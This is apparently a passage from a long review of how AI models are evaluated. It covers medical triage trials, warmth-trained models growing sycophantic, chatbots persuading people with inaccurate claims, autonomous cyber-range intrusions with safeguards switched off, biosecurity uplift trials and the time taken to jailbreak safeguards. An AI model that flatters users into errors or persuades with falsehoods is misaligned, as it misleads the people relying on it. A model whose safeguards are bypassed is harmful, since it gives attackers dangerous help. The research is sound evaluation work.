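The most widely reported test of a newer product, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the same journal two weeks after the Oxford trial. The researchers wrote 60 vignettes and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to produce 960 prompts. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each prompt. In 52% of its answers about emergencies, it chose too low a level and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

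That percentage comes from only 64 answers about four vignettes, which describe just two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such error in a further 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis. So "misses half of emergencies" is a bad summary of the study, though a product that tells someone with worsening asthma to wait a day is still worrying.

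Other results have had less attention. When the prompt mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, the recommendation changed in 13.3% of borderline cases, compared with 3.3% without the remark. Ramaswamy and colleagues stress that most of the changes were towards less urgent care, but only 21 of 40 were, and nearly all the changed answers stayed within what doctors considered acceptable. More worryingly, the crisis banner, which directs suicidal users to a helpline, appeared in all 16 answers about a patient who had thought of taking pills, but in none of the 16 once the prompt added normal laboratory results.

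OpenAI replied that people do not use ChatGPT Health this way. The prompt had required a single letter from A to D, ruled out clarifying questions and limited the model to the information supplied. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much these conditions matter. They gave the same 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in the original wording or in a patient's words, and asked for either a letter or an ordinary written answer. Two language models converted the written answers into letters.

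| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Written | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's words | Written | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

On the same four emergency vignettes, the error rate can be 17% or 50% depending on the format, and the same change of format does not always shift it in the same direction. In a separate experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, using their own asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in none of 25 answers when it had to give a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. An earlier version of their paper used such results to argue that natural conversation corrects the models' errors, but they now withdraw that as a general claim.

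They argue that many of the written "errors" were sensible. For the patient with ketoacidosis symptoms and no test results, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The scoring recorded this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed two such answers considered them appropriate and safe. The doctor also disagreed with the original study's judgment that the patient in the asthma case had to go to the emergency department.

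Their criticism of the 52% figure is convincing, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, and they don't claim that it does. They tested other systems, and the doctor who reviewed the answers co-wrote the paper. Better scoring also can't change the fact that about 60% of the written answers made the advice depend on something the user had to check or report. A doctor sees a complete plan in such an answer, but a frightened person at home has to find the meter, read it correctly, remember the threshold and then act. The Oxford trial gives reason to doubt that people will manage this without difficulty.

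The experiment does provide independent evidence on whether newer models ask questions. Of the written answers, 37% contained at least one direct question to the patient, ranging from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's "six times" is hard to interpret without the starting rate, and these figures suggest that many current models still answer before asking questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want future tests to let the model ask questions and to supply scripted replies. That would be an improvement, but it would not test what happens when a patient doesn't reply or replies incorrectly.

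### HealthBench and the missing link to users

OpenAI measures progress on health mainly with HealthBench, a benchmark it developed alongside ChatGPT Health. A model receives a conversation about health and writes the next reply. Another language model marks the reply against criteria that doctors wrote for that conversation, such as whether it advises emergency care or asks for a missing fact. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that HealthBench includes emergency triage.

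HealthBench is a clear advance on multiple-choice exam questions because its task resembles what a chatbot does, and a model can earn credit for asking a question instead of guessing. But the user's side of the conversation is written in advance and no user reads the model's reply, so the score still measures only the model. It cannot show whether a patient would have answered the model's question.

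No published study seems to have compared HealthBench scores with the decisions people make after using the same models. A higher score is evidence of better replies, but it remains an open question whether patients also make better decisions, as it was with exam scores.

### When the user is a doctor

Early trials found little benefit from giving AI to doctors, who should avoid many of the problems that members of the public had because they know which symptoms matter and can judge a diagnosis. In one trial that Bean and colleagues cite, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In another, doctors with a language model did only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it, much as the models in the Oxford trial did better alone than their users did.

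Some later results are much more favourable. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students. Those with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were. The gain was probably so large partly because the cases were very hard for unaided students. The Oxford study used common conditions, which left the models less to add.

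Expertise doesn't protect people from a model's mistakes, however. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 doctors who made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions. The researchers did not warn them that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The doctors became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they should not have. Trusting the model more would have helped users in the Oxford trial, who often left out its correct suggestions, but it would hurt them whenever the model is wrong.

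### Where the medical evidence stands

Two independent trials, in Britain and Germany, have found that a language model did not help the public choose the right level of care, which makes this the best-supported part of the Oxford result. The finding that model users were worse than controls at naming conditions does not have such support yet, and it is more open to doubts about scoring.

The results seem to conflict mostly because the studies differed in what they measured and whom they tested. Patients in Google's study felt better prepared, but nobody scored their decisions. The rheumatology students did far better with a model, but they had years of medical training and difficult cases. These findings don't contradict the Oxford trial, but they do count against any general claim that language models fail to help people with medical problems. The comparison group also matters. Robert Wachter,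 a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that a chatbot's advice is "substantially better than nothing", but the Oxford control group had far more than nothing to rely on.

No public trial has tested the claim most people care about, that someone who consults a late-2026 chatbot about a worrying symptom will decide better than someone who searches the web. OpenAI has good reasons to expect this, and the Tan study shows that the way a chatbot conducts a conversation can change how patients experience it, but a company that wants to make the claim needs a trial to support it. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, also expects the models to keep improving and says the test that counts is real-world triage. The results from China, if they appear, will be the largest body of evidence on the question, but the models they cover were already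 more than a year old by the end of 2026.

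## How to test for harms that develop during conversation

The medical trials scored a decision that people made soon after consulting a model, but other harms may take longer to appear. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening might come to rely on it too much, hear only agreement, or gradually adopt its political opinions, even if no single reply looks wrong. In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) call these interaction harms and argue that most current safety tests miss them. The lead author, Lujain Ibrahim, is a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute.

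### What tests of single answers miss

Most safety tests send a model one prompt and grade one reply. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that these tests can miss behaviour that becomes worrying only when repeated. For example, a chatbot might reasonably take a user's side in one quarrel with a friend, but if it does so after every quarrel, the user could lose the friend. The tests can also miss behaviour that starts later in a conversation. In earlier research that they cite, models' expressions of emotion and selfhood appeared disproportionately after the first reply.

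Standard test prompts also don't reflect how users differ in expertise, dialect and state of mind, even though models respond to those differences. Ibrahim and colleagues cite one study in which models responded more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English, and another in which a user's apparent identity affected whether models refused dangerous requests.

Their last objection concerns construct validity. A grader can label a reply as manipulative without knowing whether it changed the reader's mind, so researchers have to measure the effect on readers to support a claim that people were manipulated.

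An interactive evaluation follows an exchange over several turns, measures how it affects the user, or does both. The medical trial was interactive in this sense. A study with human participants is not interactive if they only rate single replies. An evaluation can also be interactive without human participants, if a simulated user reacts to what the model writes.

### The design choices in the proposal

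Ibrahim and colleagues start by identifying who might be harmed. A user may set out to hurt someone else, be harmed themselves (for example, by relying on a sympathetic chatbot and putting off professional help), or hurt others by accident, as when a manager trusts a biased model's view of a job applicant. The test task should then match how people use the model in that situation. Having a model write a whole report differs from writing it with the model, and both differ from chatting with no goal.

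For the outcome, they recommend writing down the suspected chain of causes, from a property of the model to its behaviour to the effect on the user. Researchers can then vary the behaviour and measure the effect. They might use a questionnaire such as the Decision Regret Scale, count how often people revise their work, or record whether people later follow the model's advice.

Researchers must also choose where the conversations come from. Logs of real chats are realistic and numerous enough to include rare events, but companies hold most of them, and researchers can seldom tell from them what caused what. Controlled studies with people let researchers identify causes, but they cost money and are somewhat artificial. Simulated users suit situations that would be dangerous for real people, but they have the weaknesses found in earlier comparisons with human participants.

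The proposal contains no experiment and does not say how long a study should last, though it notes that most platforms for such research support only a single session. Its principles are sensible but general, and the studies that follow better show how hard the principles are to apply.

### Warm models tested without users

Companies increasingly train chatbots to sound friendly. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether this training makes them less accurate. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's stated belief whether or not it is correct.

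The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style without changing its content. They then fine-tuned five already-trained models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, by training them a little further on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer.

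The original and warm models answered questions on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and disinformation. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. The warm models had higher error rates on all four tasks, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on TriviaQA to 8.6 on MedQA. The researchers also tested versions of the questions with added sentences in which the user expressed a feeling or proposed a wrong answer.

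| Question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Plain | 7.4 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User expresses admiration for the model or defers to it | 5.2 |
| User states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| User states a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The Synthetic Society Lab's summary of the study gives the example of the hoax that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models will identify it as a hoax, but a warm model might describe coughing as "an interesting response".

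According to the paper's abstract, errors rose by 10 to 30 points. That range is well above the average for ordinary questions and presumably describes particular models under the harder conditions. The better single figures to quote are 7.4 points for ordinary questions and about 12 when the user is sad.

There is good evidence that warmth training caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the result. Warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

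The warm models' scores on MMLU and GSM8K hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before on AdvBench, a common safety benchmark. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that standard testing may miss such risks. This holds for those three benchmarks, but the warm models did worse on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, which are also widely used, even when the user expressed no feelings. The researchers had asked for free-text answers and reworded the medical questions as if the user were asking about a relative. A developer who did the same would have found much of the problem without any human participants.

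This was mostly a static test by the standards of Ibrahim's own proposal, because the models answered one message at a time. Adding users' feelings and beliefs addresses the objection that tests treat all users alike. But the study can show only that warmth training makes models give more wrong answers, not how many people would believe those answers, because no member of the public consulted the models.

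### Political persuasion tested with users

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on people in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Kobi Hackenburg works at both the Oxford Internet Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. The three experiments used 19 models and 707 political issues. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but some took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different people. All were British adults recruited through Prolific, which also supplied participants for the medical trial.

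Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

Across all the conditions, the models moved people by an average of 9.4 points. Conversation with GPT-4.5 moved them by about 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 for a 200-word message it wrote. For GPT-4o, the figures were about 9 for conversation and 6.1 for the message. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as proof that conversation persuades better than a fixed text. The conversations did persuade better than the 200-word messages, but nine minutes of conversation can also contain far more material than a message that short. A longer text making the same points would have separated the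 effect of interaction from that of quantity.

One month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, or roughly three to four points. This is one of the more impressive results because it is hard to explain as participants briefly saying what the researchers seemed to want to hear.

The researchers also varied factors that might make a model persuasive. Giving it personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points. Using ten times as much computing power in initial training added an estimated 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight rhetorical strategies, moving people by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Telling stories and appealing to the participant's moral values did less well.

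Many of these claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims and found that 81% were accurate. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). The accuracy of the later version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to concentrate on information. In the conditions that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, models shifted people's views by 15.9 points, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

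After allowing for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that making more inaccurate claims made a model more persuasive. They also told one Llama model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Models asked for many facts most likely make false claims because they run out of good facts.

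Persuasion and accuracy do not always conflict, so developers can make a model more accurate without making it less persuasive. Among open models with the same post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Fine-tuning on successful conversations made models about 5 points more accurate without significantly changing how persuasive they were.

The researchers assigned people to conditions at random, so they can say that the conversations changed opinions. The effect on an election would depend on how many voters had such a conversation. If one in twenty did, and each moved by 9.4 points, the average across the electorate would shift by about half a point.

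### Choosing a comparison group

Two longer trials with Oxford authors show how much the findings depend on the comparison. In the first, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to control how strongly it sought a relationship, for example by simulating emotion or claiming personal experiences. They used five levels, from cold and formal to very friendly.

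In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks.

To show that using a chatbot does harm, researchers need a comparison group that goes without one or uses its normal sources. To show that a particular behaviour causes the harm, they need to compare the model with a version in which only that behaviour differs. Ordinary models already tend to agree with users, so the researchers in the sycophancy trial ran the neutral chatbot's drafts through a second step that removed any validating language. If they had used an unmodified model for comparison, they might have underestimated the effect. Comparing the sycophantic chatbot only with the challenging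 one would have mixed the effect of agreement with the effect of contradiction.

The control group had no chatbot and no task between the first and last surveys. Any difference between it and the other groups could come entirely from those groups having thought about a personal problem 12 times. Asking the control group to write about the same problems in a diary would help rule this out.

Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed emotional topics with a chatbot for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. The emotional group may have missed a benefit rather than suffered harm, because they were no worse off than 1,506 people who used the chatbot only once, while the politics group was better off. This is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to use the chatbot once or for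 a month.

A claim that AI does something better than people has to be tested by comparing the two. Hackenburg's control group shows that models can persuade, but not that they persuade better than people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with random online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions.

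### Choosing an outcome other than satisfaction

Users' ratings can favour the wrong model. In the sycophancy trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful than the neutral group did and felt better after them. In a separate study of 500 people, 54.6% preferred the sycophantic chatbot to the neutral and challenging versions. But over the trial's three weeks, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

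The difference is small, the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory, and users did not spend less time with other people. The difference doesn't prove that sycophantic chatbots damage relationships, but a developer who asked only which chatbot people liked would have had no reason to look for it.

People's behaviour can be more convincing evidence than their self-reports. At the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues let participants choose whether to spend time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. This choice is an imperfect measure of attachment, though. People were also quite likely to say goodbye to the coldest chatbot, perhaps out of politeness, and 15.8% of them felt worse afterwards.

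The test also has to measure an outcome that counts as harm. A change of political opinion does not, since a person may have heard a good argument. Hackenburg and colleagues made their result much more informative by also checking the accuracy of the models' claims. A later quiz on whether participants believed the false claims would give more direct evidence of harm.

### Choosing how long to follow people

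Researchers have to decide how long people will use a model and how long after that to measure the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues used a nine-minute conversation and followed up a month later. That design suits a study of whether opinions last, but not a study of dependence, which may take repeated use to develop.

Kirk and colleagues show that a single-session test would have exaggerated the appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots and missed the growing attachment. In the first session, participants rated these chatbots 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the advantage was 4 points. After the month, however, users of the relationship-seeking chatbots were 5.8 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. People who had used one only once showed no significant effect a month later. Four weeks of use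 brought no detectable benefit to mental health or social life.

Measuring several times also helps. Participants' sadness when conversations ended rose mainly in the final week, as they were about to lose daily access. With only a first and last survey, the increase would have looked steady.

How long a test should run depends on the harm. A month seems a reasonable minimum for checking whether a changed opinion lasts, and several weeks of use for measuring reliance or attachment. But Ibrahim and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects of sycophancy would grow or level off over months or years.

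### Ethics, pay and cost

To find out whether a chatbot harms people, researchers must expose some of them to it. Kirk and colleagues classified participants as showing signs of dependency if they grew more attached to the chatbot while liking it less. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. If the five groups were equal in size, about 810 people had a relationship-seeking chatbot, which implies about 35 additional cases. These signs are mild and not a diagnosis, but a trial that may cause this many cases needs precautions, and this one had ethical approval, informed consent and continuous monitoring.

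The people most at risk, such as teenagers and people in a mental health crisis, are the hardest to include in studies. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using simulated users in these cases, but researchers would still need chat logs or reports from real users to learn how vulnerable people react.

Paying participants also makes it harder to tell whether they want to keep talking to a model. In the sycophancy trial, people received a $10 bonus for completing all 12 sessions, so their attendance doesn't show whether they wanted to come back. In the persuasion study, participants could stop after two turns without losing pay, yet continued for seven on average. They were evidently interested, but they had signed up for a study and had nothing else to do at that moment. Weighting the results to match the British population by age, sex and education made no real difference, but it cannot correct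 for the effects of taking part in a paid study.

Small effects make long trials expensive. For 80% power, a comparison of two groups needs approximately

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation. The effect on social satisfaction was d = 0.20, which requires 392 people per group. If 15.7% drop out, as in the sycophancy trial's chatbot groups, each group has to start with about 465. Suppose there are two groups, 12 sessions of 15 minutes each, pay of $12 an hour and a $10 bonus. Payments to participants would then come to about $43,000, many times what the medical trial paid.

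### Keeping results useful when models change

The model tested in a careful study is usually out of date when the study appears. The warmth study, which *Nature* published in April 2026, used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The sycophancy trial began in January 2026 with a version from November 2024. Waiting for a newer model doesn't solve this, because that model will also be old by publication.

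It is better to study a behaviour that newer models may share. Kirk and colleagues varied the friendliness of an open Llama model because they could not have controlled the internal activity of a closed commercial one. They then scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same kind of behaviour, using a scale from −1 (cold) to 1 (very friendly). The typical 2025 model scored about 0.3, and attachment in the trial was strongest at 0.5. This gives some reason to think the results apply to models that no participant used, provided people respond to the same degree of friendliness in the same way across models.

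Ibrahim and colleagues propose something similar. Once a trial has established that a behaviour affects people, developers can test each new model for it automatically. They can then use cheap, static tests again, but with evidence of what the scores mean for users. Researchers would need to repeat the human trial from time to time, especially if new models behave in ways that the original participants never encountered.

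## Which capability and safety claims the evidence can support

A company that releases a model tends to claim that it can do certain work alone, that it helps the people who use it, that it won't give anyone a dangerous ability, and that it is safe. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. In the medical trial, for example, models that did well alone did not make the public any better at choosing care.

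### Starting from the claim

The Oxford checklist is for finding weaknesses in a benchmark, while *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts with the claim someone wants to make. That person first decides whether the claim concerns something directly measurable (a "criterion") or an abstract ability such as reasoning, then checks whether the test measured the same thing. If not, they decide whether the score predicts what the claim is about directly or only through some abstract ability.

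Suppose a model does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone might claim that it can also answer the linear algebra questions in a textbook. Those answers can be measured directly, so showing that olympiad scores predict them is enough, without defining mathematical reasoning. The claim that the model reasons like a human expert requires a definition of mathematical reasoning, agreement between different tests of it, and evidence that the scores don't reflect something else, such as memory.

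Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish several kinds of validity that the Oxford review treats as aspects of construct validity. They also include consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using a test. For example, Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. If those benchmarks don't capture the risk, the law will impose its heaviest duties on the wrong models.

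Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To support the claim that a model can answer such questions, which GPQA measures directly, a developer has to show only that the questions cover the subjects fairly and that the result holds in other settings where people would apply it. The claim that the model has general reasoning abilities needs far more evidence. Bean and colleagues made a similar distinction for GSM8K, between school mathematics and logical reasoning. In their framework, Salaudeen and colleagues do not specify how much evidence is enough, and they call their own ratings of the GPQA claims subjective.

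Applied to the four claims that companies make, the approach gives roughly this:

| Claim | What to find out | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this alone | Did it finish the task, and under what conditions? | The finished work, or a realistic test without users |
| People do better with it | How do they do compared with similar people who lack it? | A trial with the intended users |
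| It gives people dangerous abilities | How large an increase in ability can the evidence rule out? | Benchmarks as a warning, then a trial |
| It is safe to release | How much harm is likely with the safeguards in place? | The evidence above, plus attacks on the safeguards and monitoring after release |

### What a model can do alone

Testing a claim about what a model can do alone doesn't require a trial with human users. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such claims on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised AISI's hardest range in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure problem stopped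 the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

Zero Energy is a good test because it has stronger controls than AISI's earlier range, which simulated a small, weakly defended network. It also has no intentionally planted route to compromise, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so a model can't succeed by guessing which weakness the designers had in mind.

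AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards, can break into a hardened but undefended simulated network from that starting point. A claim about real companies needs evidence that the result carries over, for instance from a range with active defenders. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now. That seems the right response even without that evidence, since the quickest run cost an estimated $50 in computing.

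Mathematical proofs need even less interpretation. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts describes the result in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). Lean, a program that checks every logical step, verified the proof. The task was real mathematical research, so nobody has to judge how well it represents such research. Contamination is not a concern either, because the training data does not contain the answer to an open problem.

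A single success shows that something is possible, but not how often it happens. In October 2026 OpenAI posted manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, says the model had been given about 4,000 problems. A mathematician with another open problem can reasonably try the model but shouldn't count on an answer.

A model's failure on a test is much weaker evidence than success, because a strict answer format or a lack of effort by the testers can hide an ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes how better instructions and tools raised one model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, although the model itself was unchanged. The same report found that leading models still struggled with realistic attacks that had several stages, but within a year that had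 changed.

### Whether people do better with it

METR's trials with software developers show that a model's benefit to users can differ from its own ability and is hard to measure. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

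Models working alone were improving quickly at the time. AISI found that by mid-2025 the best succeeded more than 40% of the time on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, up from under 5% in late 2023. The two findings are compatible because AISI used well-defined tasks, while Becker and colleagues studied people who knew their own code very well and may have had little to gain from help. A student writing a first program could have had a very different result.

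METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Neither result rules out no effect. METR also considers the data unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they chose. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

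Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the other seven. AI then saves 15% of the total time. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find no saving.

METR thinks it likely that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before. That judgement is plausible, but it relies largely on conversations with participants, and METR's first trial found that developers' estimates of their speed can be quite unreliable. The later trial does not support the claim that current AI tools slow experienced developers down, as older ones were said to, or any particular figure for a speed-up. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks.

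In education, too, a model's ability should not be taken as evidence of a benefit. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in comparisons between sections of the same course. Students also used their courses' online learning systems much less. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) discusses this trial alongside a study in which a little AI-assisted practice may have helped struggling middle-school pupils with mathematics. Neither study can support a claim as broad as "AI tutoring works". A claim has to specify the students, the tutor and the outcome, which should normally be what students can do once they no longer have the tutor.

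### Whether it gives people dangerous abilities

The same kind of trial can test whether a model gives people dangerous abilities. A company should stop claiming that its health chatbot helps people if a trial finds no significant difference, but when a trial finds no significant increase in a dangerous ability, the company still has to show that the trial would have detected an increase large enough to worry about.

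*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They worked without guidance for eight weeks on a series of tasks chosen for their relevance to biosecurity. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of those without.

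The researchers had chosen these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks. One of them, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to METR's (2026) article on the trial's lessons. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with the models and 12% without. Benchmark scores, and the predictions of experts who knew them, were therefore a poor guide to what novices would achieve.

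But the trial is less reassuring than its headline result suggests. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so if 6.6% of people succeed without a model, the rate with one could be from about 1.6% to 17%. People with the models also tended to get further through the individual tasks. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

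A computer-based study found that models helped novices much more, which is more worrying for biosecurity. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and computing tasks from eight benchmarks, some of which allowed many hours of work. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them. The abstract describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high.

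Models answering alone often did better than the novices who used them. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 0.49 and the assisted novices 0.25. Assisted novices did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, scoring 0.28 against the best model's 0.21. This result may be weak evidence, because a few participants found questions from the test posted in full online. The study was also small and only partly randomised. Ten participants alternated between working with and without models, in a fixed order.

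These results are compatible if models help novices more with answering questions than with laboratory work. AISI similarly found that novices with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for an experiment. AISI also says that in its internal studies, novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link between use and success. AISI's report has too little detail about its internal studies to explain the difference.

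*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) weakens the conclusion that the need for practical skill protects society from models that know a lot. The researchers, working with the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, reread the conversations and notebooks from the laboratory trial. Of the 60 participants with models who reached one planning stage, 56 seemed to make the right choice there. The notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a workable plan, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, so some of the failures that looked like a lack of manual skill began with a model's mistake.

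Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The 2025 result is therefore poor evidence about models released since then, though only a new trial could show that novices would succeed with current models. The most defensible claim is that mid-2025 models did not greatly increase novices' success in that laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

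### Whether it is safe to release

A safety benchmark score comes closest to supporting a release when it measures something definite. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that the newer model resists those attempts better, but it does not mean that an attacker has only an 8.5% chance of success. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, but attackers can choose the methods that work best.

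The effort needed to bypass a system's safeguards is often more informative than its refusal rate. AISI has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested. Finding a method that worked for a wide range of biological misuse requests took an expert 10 minutes on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Developers can compare these times with the patience and skill of the attackers they are worried about.

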